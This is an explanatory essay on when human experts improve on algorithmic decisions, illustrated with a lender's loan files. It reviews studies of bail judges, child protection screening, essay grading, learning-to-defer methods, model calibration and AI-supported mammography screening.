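The simplest advantage a human expert can have is knowing a fact that nobody recorded. Emergency doctors often use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine characteristics such as blood pressure and haemoglobin, to judge how dangerous a patient's internal bleeding is. Alur, Laine and colleagues point out in *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) that the score leaves out blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. A doctor can ask the patient about them.

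An expert may also know about a change too recent to appear in the model's data. If a town's largest employer announced yesterday that it would close, its workers' bank statements still show three months of full salaries. Experts may also do better on rare cases. A model trained on 200,000 applicants, only four of them beekeepers, has little basis for judging an income that arrives every August, and a loan officer from a beekeeping family might judge it better. But an officer who remembers one beekeeper who defaulted may read too much into that case.

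Finally, she may know how a record came about. A zero in a database can mean that something never happened or that nobody looked. If one bank marks accounts as "closed by lender" whenever it merges two branches, an officer who used to work there can ignore a mark that the model counts against the applicant.

The lender can remove some of these advantages by collecting more data. Once the application form asks about floods, the model can use the answer as well.

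### How a less accurate expert can add value

Complementarity means that a human and a model together do better than either does alone. An expert who makes more mistakes than the model can still improve their joint decisions, as long as she makes her mistakes about different people. Suppose the lender tests its model and a loan officer on 100 past applicants whose repayment history it knows.

| Applicants | Files | Model right | Loan officer right |
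|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 85 | 82 | 68 |
| Income fell during the flood | 15 | 6 | 13 |
| All | 100 | 88 | 81 |

The model is more accurate overall, but the lender would get 95 files right if it followed the officer on the flood files and the model on the rest. It would get only 81 right if the officer decided every file herself.

Alur, Laine and colleagues describe how this can happen with a simple model. The outcome Y depends on X, which the algorithm can see, and on U, which only the expert can see:

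Y = X + U + noise

The algorithm estimates the effect of X precisely. The expert's prediction, Ŷ, is cruder:

Ŷ = sign(X) + sign(U) + noise

Here "sign" means that she registers only whether something is good or bad, not how good or bad. She treats a slightly low income like a very low one, and her mood adds some noise. The algorithm can easily be more accurate than she is, but it has no information about U.

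The table doesn't prove that the officer knows anything about the flood, though. With only two possible answers, random guessing would get seven or eight of the 15 flood files right on average, which also beats the model's six. Anyone who searches for groups of files on which a model does badly will find some where even guessing would beat it.

### The swap test, step by step

Alur, Laine and colleagues designed a statistical test to separate an expert's knowledge from luck. The test starts by assuming that her predictions (Ŷ) add no information about the outcome (Y) beyond the recorded data (X), written Y ⫫ Ŷ | X. Among people with the same X, her predictions would then be unrelated to what happens to them, so swapping her predictions between two such people should not systematically change her accuracy.

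1. Pair people whose recorded data are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the expert's errors on these pairs.
3. For each pair, toss a coin. On heads, swap her two predictions and leave the outcomes alone.
4. Count the errors again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, say 1,000.
6. Find how often the swapped predictions beat the real ones, counting each tie as a win or a loss at random.

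A small share in step 6 means her accuracy depended on who got which prediction, so she must have been using something outside the recorded data.

Here is the test on six pairs of loan applicants. Within each pair, A and B look the same to the model.

| Pair | What happened | What the officer predicted | Errors | Errors after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A repaid, B defaulted | A repays, B defaults | 0 | 2 |
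| 2 | A repaid, B defaulted | A repays, B defaults | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | A repaid, B defaulted | A repays, B defaults | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | A repaid, B defaulted | A defaults, B repays | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | Both repaid | A repays, B defaults | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | A repaid, B defaulted | Both repay | 1 | 1 |

The officer made four errors. Swapping changes nothing in pairs 5 and 6, so only the first four pairs matter, and they can be swapped or left alone in 16 equally likely ways. One of these (swapping only pair 4) gives fewer than four errors, and four give exactly four. Counting each tie as half a case, the swapped predictions do better in 3 cases out of 16, or about 19%. That is too often to rule out luck, even though she told three of the four pairs apart.

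Alur, Laine and colleagues ran the test on 3,617 emergency patients with internal bleeding at three hospitals. They treated a doctor's decision to admit a patient as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment, die within 30 days or come back after an early discharge. In 100 pairs of patients who matched on all nine inputs to the score, a swap would have increased the errors in five pairs and reduced them in one, and the test result was about 6%. With 1,000 matching pairs, the counts were 42 and 2, and the result was below 0.1%.

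The test suggests that a hospital that replaced these doctors with a rule admitting everyone with a score above one would gain accuracy but lose information it could have used. The doctors admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% of all patients turned out to need it, and were right 55% of the time. The rule would have been right 60% of the time and caught 98% of the patients who needed care, compared with the doctors' 99%.

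### What the test cannot show

A low result doesn't identify what the expert knows. If the doctors' advantage came entirely from asking about blood thinners, the hospital could add that question to the score and might then need the doctors less. An expert may also know something the model doesn't despite a high result, because a test with only a few pairs can miss it, as the loan example shows.

Pairing is also hard when files are detailed, because hardly any two applicants have matching bank statements. If the lender pairs people who are only similar, the officer may be responding to a difference visible in the file. The lender could instead pair applicants with the same model score. The test would then show whether the officer adds anything to this particular model, but a better model might extract the same information from the file.

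Lending creates another difficulty because refused applicants leave no repayment record to test predictions against, and an officer can change the outcome of a loan she approves, for example by arranging smaller instalments for someone she doubts will repay. Alur, Laine and colleagues assume that the expert's decision doesn't affect the outcome. To meet that condition, the lender would have to record officers' predictions on a sample of files and then lend on the same terms whatever they predicted, and would therefore make some bad loans.

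The test also doesn't measure how much the expert's knowledge improves predictions. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, a later paper by Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), measures this for groups of cases that a set of models can't tell apart. Within such a group, using the expert's judgment as an extra input reduces the mean squared error by at least 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)², apart from a small approximation term.

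Suppose the lender's model gives 100 applicants the same 50% chance of repaying, and 50 of them would repay. The officer predicts repayment for 35 of those 50 and for 15 of the others. The covariance between her predictions and repayment is 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1, so using her predictions can reduce the squared error by 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21. To get this reduction, the lender raises its estimate to 70% for the applicants she predicts will repay and lowers it to 30% for the rest. If it treated her predictions as certain, the squared error would be 0.30, higher than the 0.25 it would have without her predictions.

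The same paper applies the idea to 500 chest X-rays, eight leading algorithms and three radiologists. Overall, the radiologists were no better than the algorithms at diagnosing a collapsed lung. But all eight algorithms diagnosed a collapse in 148 patients, nearly 30% of the total, and the radiologists correctly cleared between 19% and 48% of the patients in this group who didn't have one. The radiologists had only the X-rays, so their advantage came from how they read them.

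However, the radiologists also missed between 7% and 27% of the real collapses in that group, so a hospital more worried about missed diagnoses than false alarms might still prefer the algorithms. The researchers also treated the majority vote of five other radiologists as the correct diagnosis, which may have favoured people with the same training.

### What hundreds of experiments show on average

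Useful human knowledge is necessary for complementarity but does not guarantee it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the gaps as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

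The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One team of researchers found both patterns with the same experimental design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. In classifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%.

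In more than 95% of these systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. This is a problem for the lender, because its model is probably more accurate than its reviewers on most files.

Generative AI hasn't changed the pattern. In October 2026 the same team published a second synthesis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), this time carried out mostly by AI agents. It covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with generative AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 effect sizes support the second figure, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the team checked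 only 30 at each stage. But the two syntheses share almost no studies, so their agreement adds some support for the pattern.

In the newer synthesis, human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. AI explanations were also associated with larger gains over people working alone, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no effect of explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as hypotheses because experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in many ways.

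Both averages may understate what experts can do at work. A participant who judges a hotel review has the same text as the AI and usually no private knowledge of the hotel. Most experiments also overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling them whether their decisions were right, according to *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), which re-analyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 synthesis. The studies that gave such feedback showed somewhat better results for humans and AI combined, though the evidence is tentative.

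### Judges who override a risk score

Bail judges have experience and information of their own. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who decided whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm predicted each defendant's risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, and recommended release or detention, but the judges could override it. The data cover October 2016 to March 2020, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

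A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one even if she is equally good at judging risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have followed if the algorithm had released the 70% with the lowest scores. Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released, but the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from the records of more lenient judges.

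On average, the judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by tossing a coin. In all, 90% did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better.

To find out why, Angelova and colleagues built another algorithm that imitated the judges' decisions using only the recorded information. The best judges did better than their imitation, which suggests that they drew on relevant facts outside the record. The other judges did worse than their imitation, so whatever they added was mostly noise. For example, they gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After someone on release was arrested for a serious violent crime, these judges also detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases, with no detectable effect on misconduct.

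In a survey, the best judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The algorithm's data included none of these factors, but only some of them helped the judges predict misconduct.

The estimates depend on statistical extrapolation and on the assumption that judges care only about misconduct, but the results held up under several methods and definitions. A court could reduce misconduct by banning overrides, but it would also lose the helpful overrides made by 10% of judges. These judges have about as many years of experience as the others, although they are less likely to have worked in law enforcement, so the court would have to identify them by their results.

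### Child protection workers and faulty scores

Workers at a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report, calculated from its administrative records. Workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate the cases with the highest risk of a child's removal from home. The county later discovered that a technical fault had made some scores wrong, often because a database query had returned zero.

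*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to test whether workers noticed bad scores. Workers investigated 66% of the cases that the system flagged for mandatory investigation, but only 57% of those it flagged by mistake. They resisted some of the wrong flags but followed most of them.

The workers did much better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The agency then offered services in more than half of the investigated cases where the score was too low, compared with 15% of the others, so the workers seem to have picked out families with real needs.

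De-Arteaga and colleagues believe it helped that workers could still open the original records, where the missing information was correct, and had learned to judge cases before the score existed. The study is good evidence that people can compensate for a data fault. However, it mostly compares workers' decisions with the score the system should have shown, so it doesn't establish that they would do better than a model that works properly.

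In *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (2026), Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills report on a randomised trial they ran in another US county, which measured what happened to the children. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate, and for a random selection of families they could consult a score for the risk that a child would end up in foster care. In a sample of 4,681, access to the score reduced hospital admissions for injuries by 21%, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

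The teams investigated no more high-scoring children than before, so they didn't get this result by following the score. Notes from their meetings suggest that the tool, which summarised a family's history, left them more time to discuss what had recently changed at home. Grimon and Mills also suggest that the teams looked for children whom an investigation would help, and these aren't always the children at highest risk. For example, a family with a very high score may already have had three investigations that made no difference.

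The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, for legal and practical reasons. The 21% reduction compares teams with the score to teams without it. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score would also have done better than the algorithm alone, but that estimate depends on their modelling.

### Teacher applications in Ghana

In *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025) let the AI decide alone. They worked with a Ghanaian non-profit that places graduates as teachers in poor rural schools. Applicants write six short essays, and evaluators grade each from 1 to 5 using a detailed rubric. Those who score at least 18 in total can attend a day of interviews and exercises, where different assessors decide whom to hire without knowing the earlier grades.

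The researchers randomly assigned 697 applications to one of three procedures. In the first, a human graded the essays. In the second, a human recorded a grade, saw the grade suggested by the language model GPT-4, and then chose a final grade. In the third, only GPT-4's grade counted. Full automation increased hiring success by about 11 percentage points, or 73%, over human grading. Using GPT-4 as an assistant brought no significant improvement, because evaluators overrode it in most cases.

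The evaluators had the same essays that GPT-4 had graded and no private facts about the applicants. They increasingly marked down essays written with a language model, although the rubric didn't tell them to, and they were about 25% less likely to follow GPT-4's advice on those essays. Using a language model might have been a sensible sign of low effort when few people did it, but about 60% of these applicants had, so it probably distinguished poorly between them.

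"Success" here means that an applicant got through the interview day and joined the programme, so the 11-point gain doesn't show that the AI chose better teachers. Part of the gain could also come from inviting more applicants. The non-profit invited 494 of the 697 applicants, or 71%, compared with about half in a typical year. If GPT-4 passed more people than the human graders did, it would produce more hires even without ranking applicants better. That may still be worthwhile for an organisation that often has unfilled places, but a lender that approved more loans would also get more bad ones.

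### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. The child protection trial compares people who have a score with people who don't, while the bail study compares people with the algorithm. In both syntheses by Vaccaro and colleagues, human-AI combinations do well against people alone but badly against the algorithm alone. A lender could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same reviewers depending on which kind of evidence it cited.

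The rest seems to depend on what people know and how they use it. Child protection teams had details of the latest allegation, which the score did not include. The Ghanaian evaluators had no comparable information. Most of the judges had extra information but drew the wrong conclusions from it.

People also give the model's advice the wrong weight. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. When the AI disagreed with a person's first judgment, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and still adopted it 20% of the time if it was wrong.

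In 100 typical cases, the AI disagreed with the person in 34, and was right in 21 of those and wrong in 13. At the rates above, people ended up right in about 17 or 18 of the 34. If they had always accepted the AI's answer, they would have been right in 21. Automation bias did some harm, but people lost more by rejecting right answers. Telling reviewers to distrust the model would have made the results worse.

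Berger and colleagues suggest collecting the human and AI judgments separately and having a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, break any tie. In simulations on the same data, this improved accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points over giving people the AI's advice. But the tie-breakers were right in only about 21 of the 34 disagreements, no more often than the AI. The method corrects how much weight people give the AI, but does little to identify the cases where the first person knows better.

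### Losing the skill to disagree

Experts who rely on AI for years may lose the skill that made them worth consulting. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues that provides some of the first direct evidence of this risk. Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

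That is a large fall, but the study wasn't a randomised trial, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between the two periods. The study covered only about three months on either side of the AI's introduction, which seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have grown used to the AI's help and searched less carefully when it was off. The result is the same for patients, but a change of habit might be easier to reverse.

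Newer trials provide little evidence about long-term loss of skill. The heart-sound experiment suggests only that people can stop using a skill before they lose it. Everett and colleagues name loss of skill as a risk of diagnostic AI, but the clinicians in their study worked on the cases for no more than an hour.

Experts who never learn the skill could be a bigger problem. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the Allegheny workers had learned to read raw case records before the score existed, and ask whether people hired later would catch the same faults. The lender will face this question when its older loan officers retire. A new officer may well know about the flood, because she lives in the same town. But if she has always worked with a score on the screen, she may not be able to tell from a plumber's bank statements whether the business has recovered.

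The lender could watch for this by having both new and experienced officers judge a few hundred files a year without the model. If the new ones did clearly worse, it could give them more unaided practice while the experienced officers were still there to teach them.

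## How cases are divided between model and expert

A loan officer who knows about the flood can improve the decision on the plumber's file, but she has little to add to the file of a nurse with ten years of steady salary. An organisation with limited expert time therefore has to choose which cases its experts see. It also has to choose whether they see the model's answer before giving their own.

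### Three arrangements and their cost in time

So far the lender's model has advised on every file and a person has made each decision. At six minutes per file, that takes 1,000 hours a month and leaves 490 errors, only ten fewer than the model makes alone.

The lender could instead use deferral, a rule by which the system hands some cases to a person and decides the rest itself. Suppose its experts review only the 2,000 files on which the model is least certain, spending 30 minutes on each for the same total of 1,000 hours. If the model's uncertainty predicts its errors well, these files might contain 350 of the 500 errors. If the experts catch 70% of those errors and wrongly override 2% of the correct decisions, they miss 105 errors and add 33 new ones. The other 150 errors are in files they don't review, so 288 errors remain in total.

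This gain comes partly from sorting the files and partly from spending more time on each one. If the experts still spent six minutes per file and caught only 40% of the errors, 393 would remain, but the work would take 200 hours instead of 1,000.

The lender could also use the tie-breaking method of Berger and colleagues, in which a second person steps in when the first person and the model disagree. They give a formula for its accuracy. If each person is right with probability h, the model is right with probability m, and all of them err independently, then:

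accuracy = hm + h²(1 − m) + h(1 − h)m

The first term covers files on which the first person and the model are both right. The other two cover disagreements that the second person settles correctly. If the lender's reviewers are right on 90% of files without help, they disagree with the model on 1,400 files, and 190 errors remain. If they are right on only 80%, 560 errors remain, which is more than the model makes alone.

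The gain is smaller if reviewers tend to make mistakes on the same files as the model. If the reviewers are right on 90% of all files but on only 60% of those the model gets wrong, about 387 errors remain.

| Arrangement | Human time per month | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Model advises on every file | 1,000 hours | 490 |
| Model hands over 2,000 uncertain files | 1,000 hours | 288 |
| Independent judgments, second person breaks ties | 1,110 to 1,140 hours | 190 to 387 |

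Tie-breaking would take more work if people and the model disagreed more often, because each disagreement goes to a second person. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, this happened in 22% to 49% of cases. They suggest having the strongest experts review only these disputed cases. Compared with AI advice, a strong tie-breaker raised accuracy by about 6 to 17 percentage points, depending on how good the first person was, while a weak one lowered it by 1 to 3 points. The researchers paired judgments that people had already made separately, so these figures don't show how experts would behave if they knew that every case they saw was disputed.

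### The deferral rule

Deferral uses the least human time per decision, but it depends on handing over the right files. The rule is to hand a case over when the model's expected error exceeds the expert's expected error plus the cost of asking her:

P(model wrong | x) > P(expert wrong | x) + c

Here x is all the information in the file that is available to the system, and c is the cost of the expert's time as a fraction of the cost of a wrong decision. If half an hour of the expert's time costs the lender €25 and a wrong decision costs €500 on average, c is 0.05. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves that when the expert's time is free and all errors count equally, no other rule results in fewer errors.

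Three invented files show how the rule differs from simply handing over whatever the model is unsure about.

| Applicant | Model's risk of error | Expert's risk of error | Difference | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee with an unexplained gap in salary | 30% | 10% | 20 points | Expert |
| Founder of a company with no sales yet | 30% | 28% | 2 points | Model |
| Shopkeeper in the flooded town | 12% | 3% | 9 points | Expert |

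If every file with a risk above 20% went to an expert, the expert would get the founder's file, where they can barely improve on the model, but not the shopkeeper's, where they know about the flood. Changing the threshold wouldn't help, because any threshold low enough to include the shopkeeper's file would also include the founder's.

Thresholds of this kind go back to work by C. Chow in the 1950s. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced the term "learning to defer" for the alternative and showed that a threshold gives the best result if the expert is equally good at every case, because then only the model's risk varies. In their counterexample, a model is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment, but the doctor it is paired with is even worse, so the model should decide those cases despite its uncertainty.

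Sometimes the best person to ask is someone other than the expert. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes deferral from clarification, in which the system keeps the decision and asks a question when the answer is likely to be useful enough to justify asking. The lender could ask the employee what happened during the gap in her salary, which would cost far less than half an hour of an expert's time.

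### Training the model and the rule together

The lender could train its model as usual, train another model to predict when the expert is right, and compare the two estimates. That follows the rule, but it wastes some of the first model's capacity on applicants the expert will handle anyway. This matters because a simple model can't fit every kind of applicant well.

Madras and colleagues therefore trained the model and the hand-over rule together. For each past case, the system either answers or passes the case to the decision-maker, and training lowers the total error from both. They tested this on criminal records from the COMPAS dataset, using a simulated decision-maker who had one extra piece of information. For younger defendants, they reversed the decision-maker's predictions 30% of the time. The system learned to hand over more of the older defendants' cases. The best combinations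 were more accurate than the model or the decision-maker alone, even though the decision-maker was less accurate than the model.

Mozannar and Sontag found a flaw in this kind of training. In one of their image experiments, the system learned never to hand anything over. The model's measured loss on its training images fell towards zero while the expert's stayed the same, so passing never looked worthwhile. Their own method gives the model one more possible output, "defer", alongside the ordinary answers:

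loss = −log(share given to the correct answer) − [expert was right] × log(share given to "defer")

The bracket equals 1 if the expert got that training case right and 0 if she didn't. The shares of all outputs add up to 1, so training raises the share of "defer" only on the kinds of case she tends to get right. Suppose an applicant has a 70% chance of repaying and the expert is right about such applicants 80% of the time. With ideal training, "repays" gets 0.7/1.8, or 39%, "defaults" gets 0.3/1.8, or 17%, and "defer" gets 0.8/1.8, or 44%. "Defer" has the largest share, so the case goes to the expert.

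In 200 artificial problems where a simple model couldn't fit everyone, joint training was more accurate than the separately trained pair by an average of 6.4 percentage points. With real annotators' labels on small photographs, the gain was 1.2 points (96.3% against 95.1%). But the jointly trained system handed 48% of the photographs to the expert, compared with about 21% for the separate pair. An organisation that pays for its experts' time might reasonably prefer the separate pair despite its lower accuracy.

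Another of their experiments shows that the combined system can be more biased than either the model or the expert alone. A model for detecting offensive tweets had a false-positive rate 0.23 higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. The simulated expert's gap was only 0.03. Under the confidence-based hand-over, the gap for the whole system was 0.45, and joint training did not do significantly better. The lender would therefore have to compare refusal rates after the hand-over, not just check the model and the experts separately.

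### Experts who tire, queue and change

Later work mostly relaxes the assumptions made in 2020. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that the earlier training methods can miss a perfect division of cases even when one of the models under consideration would produce it. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) proposes a way to choose among several experts without this training, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with a pool of experts that changes while the system runs.

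An expert's reliability also changes during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy women they correctly cleared) fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. P(expert wrong | x) in the rule therefore depends on the time as well as the file. Their system estimates it from the expert's recent right and wrong answers, and keeps more cases for the model when her accuracy seems to be falling. The system did better than ordinary deferral on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, but the experts in these tests were simulated and their accuracy drifted in a set pattern.

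The lender could not copy this directly because it learns whether a loan was a good idea only months later, too late to detect that the loan officer is having a bad morning. It could instead plant files with known answers among her cases, or limit how many difficult files she reads in a row.

In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the cost of asking an expert, c, depends on the queue. If 300 files are already waiting, one more delays other applicants, and the lender might raise c from 0.05 to 0.15. The employee's file, with a difference of 20 points, would still go to an expert, but the shopkeeper's, with a difference of nine, would stay with the model until the queue shortened.

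An expert may also agree that an answer looks wrong but be unable to fix it. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) rank answers by "review value", which is the estimated risk of error multiplied by how correctable and how serious the error would be, divided by the cost of review. They built 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, and allowed review of 144. Ranking by review value caught almost the same number of wrong answers as ranking by risk alone, but about 102 of them could be corrected from the available evidence, compared with about 43 for risk alone. After these corrections, 72% of all the wrong answers remained uncorrected with review value, compared with 88% with risk alone.

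The researchers set the correctability scores themselves and used fixed rules in place of human reviewers, so the gain may be a different size in practice. The ranking prioritised wrong numbers, which a reviewer can replace from the table, and in one breakdown it left every overstated claim unreviewed. When the researchers weighted errors by seriousness, this ranking left more harm than ranking by risk did. At the lender, a similar ranking would prioritise misread bank statements over doubtful judgments about a new business, so those judgments would need a separate check.

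### Mammography: CoDoC and MASAI

Breast screening suits deferral because most images show no cancer, radiologists are scarce, and many programmes have two radiologists read each image. In 2023, researchers at Google and partner institutions published CoDoC, which uses past cases to learn where clinicians outperform a model across the range of its scores, and defers to clinicians only for cases with those scores. The researchers tested it on archived British mammograms, so it did not affect any patient's care. It produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading without missing more cancers, and would have cut clinicians' workload by 66%.

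The Swedish MASAI trial tested a more cautious design on real patients. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software never cleared a woman on its own, whereas CoDoC would have let the model decide some cases alone.

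Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues counted 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the control group, a reduction of 44%. That works out at about 1.2 readings per woman instead of 2.1. Radiologists in the AI group also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results: 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Interval cancers are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes this as 12% fewer interval cancers (82 against 93), but the difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the ratio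 runs from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did so.

Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without (its sensitivity), while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The rise in sensitivity came mainly from the extra cancers found at screening. Some of those cancers might never have caused harm, and the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. It also can't separate the effect of the hand-over rule from the effect of the marks on the images.

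MASAI is still the best evidence that a model can direct expert time safely, because it followed patients for two years and nearly halved the reading workload. It supports moving cases from two readers to one. A lender that moved 8,000 files from one reader to none would go further than the trial did.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the examination went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The researchers found that this method worked better than conventional reading, but it doesn't reduce the number of first readings and it adds consensus meetings.

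### Regrading only the doubtful answers

Teachers who use a language model to grade student work face the lender's problem on a smaller scale. *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports on a trial, supported by the sector body Jisc, in which UK universities and colleges kept a person in charge of all AI marking. The trial found that AI marking with this oversight might save no time, because a teacher who reads the work and the AI's feedback properly repeats much of the marking. Teachers may instead skim both and click "next".

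Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, tried sending teachers only the doubtful grades. They had three small language models grade 46 students' answers to 130 programming questions, with each model grading every answer 20 times. The most common score was used as the grade, and certainty was measured as the share of runs that gave that score. For example, if 11 of 20 runs gave full marks, certainty was 55%. Grades below a fixed level of certainty went to a human grader.

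Having people regrade only the doubtful scores cut manual grading time by 40% to 90%, depending on the assignment and the set-up. When the researchers combined all three models, 70% to 90% of students' grades fell within the range that human graders had given. The researchers simulated the regrading by replacing each doubtful score with one that a person had already given. Those people hadn't seen the model's grade, so the simulation doesn't account for any tendency to defer to it.

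Korthals and colleagues set the threshold at the level that best balanced missed errors against unnecessary regrading on the first assignment. Unlike the deferral rule, this method doesn't account for how much better the teacher is than the model on each question or what her time is worth. A department might accept more errors on weekly exercises than on a final exam.

### When the model is confidently wrong

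All of these savings depend on the model being less certain about the files it gets wrong. A model is well calibrated if, among files to which it assigns a 10% risk of error, about 10% are wrong. Suppose the lender's model is badly calibrated, and only 100 of its 500 errors are among the 2,000 files it marks as least certain, the same number the lender would expect in 2,000 files chosen at random. The experts miss 30 of those 100 errors and add 38 new ones, and they never see the other 400, so 468 errors remain instead of 288.

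The experts' 1,000 hours cost €50,000 at €50 an hour, whether calibration is good or bad. With good calibration, they prevent 212 errors, which saves €106,000 at €500 per error. With bad calibration, they work just as hard and just as well but prevent only 32 errors, which saves €16,000.

Asking a model the same question many times doesn't reveal all of its mistakes. In the grading experiment, single runs gave students too few points, and taking the most common of 20 scores reduced this bias but didn't remove it. If the model makes the same mistake in all 20 runs, its certainty is 100%, so no teacher reviews the grade.

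Mammography has a similar problem. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the software version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of screen-detected cancers but only 45% of interval cancers. Some of the remaining interval cancers may not have been visible yet at screening. A rule that gave second readings only to mammograms with the top score would have left more than half of the interval cancers with one reader.

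To find confident errors, the lender has to re-examine a random sample of the automated files, because these errors don't appear in the files it sends to experts. In a sample of 400 of the 8,000 automated files, it should find seven or eight errors if calibration is good and about 20 if it is as bad as in the example. That difference is large enough to notice, but at half an hour per file, the review would take a fifth of the experts' time.

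### When the data or the experts' work changes

Calibration can also fail after launch. If a factory closes, a model trained before the closure may still rate its former employees' files as safe as before. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a sepsis model, already used in hospitals, that scored 0.63 in an independent test, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. A hospital that used the model's scores to decide which patients a doctor should see would do only somewhat better than choosing at random.

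A software upgrade can also change how cases are divided. The newer version of the mammography software gave its top score to 94% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87%, but it did no better on interval cancers. A clinic that kept its old cut-off after the upgrade would unintentionally send a different set of women to two readers, so it would need to recheck the cut-off with each new version.

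Deferral also hides the evidence of such changes. The system in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* gets human feedback only on cases it defers, and only after a delay. If it wrongly predicts that it can handle shopkeepers' cases without experts, it stops deferring them and never receives the corrections that would show the mistake.

The experts' own judgment may shift too. Among the 2,000 uncertain files, 17.5% of the recommendations are wrong, compared with 5% overall. Frequent errors may keep the experts alert, but they may also get out of practice with ordinary files, the problem Bainbridge described, and the lender will need them to handle all 10,000 if the model fails. Mixing the random sample of automated files into their work, without labels, would let them practice on ordinary cases and let the lender check calibration. The experts would also be less likely to assume that something is wrong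 with every file they see.

### When the law requires a person

If the law requires a person to decide a case, the case must go to a person however confident the model is. The lender needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR for the refusals among its 8,000 automated files. Canada's rule for high-impact federal decisions and Arizona's rule for insurance denials are stricter, requiring a human decision in every case they cover.

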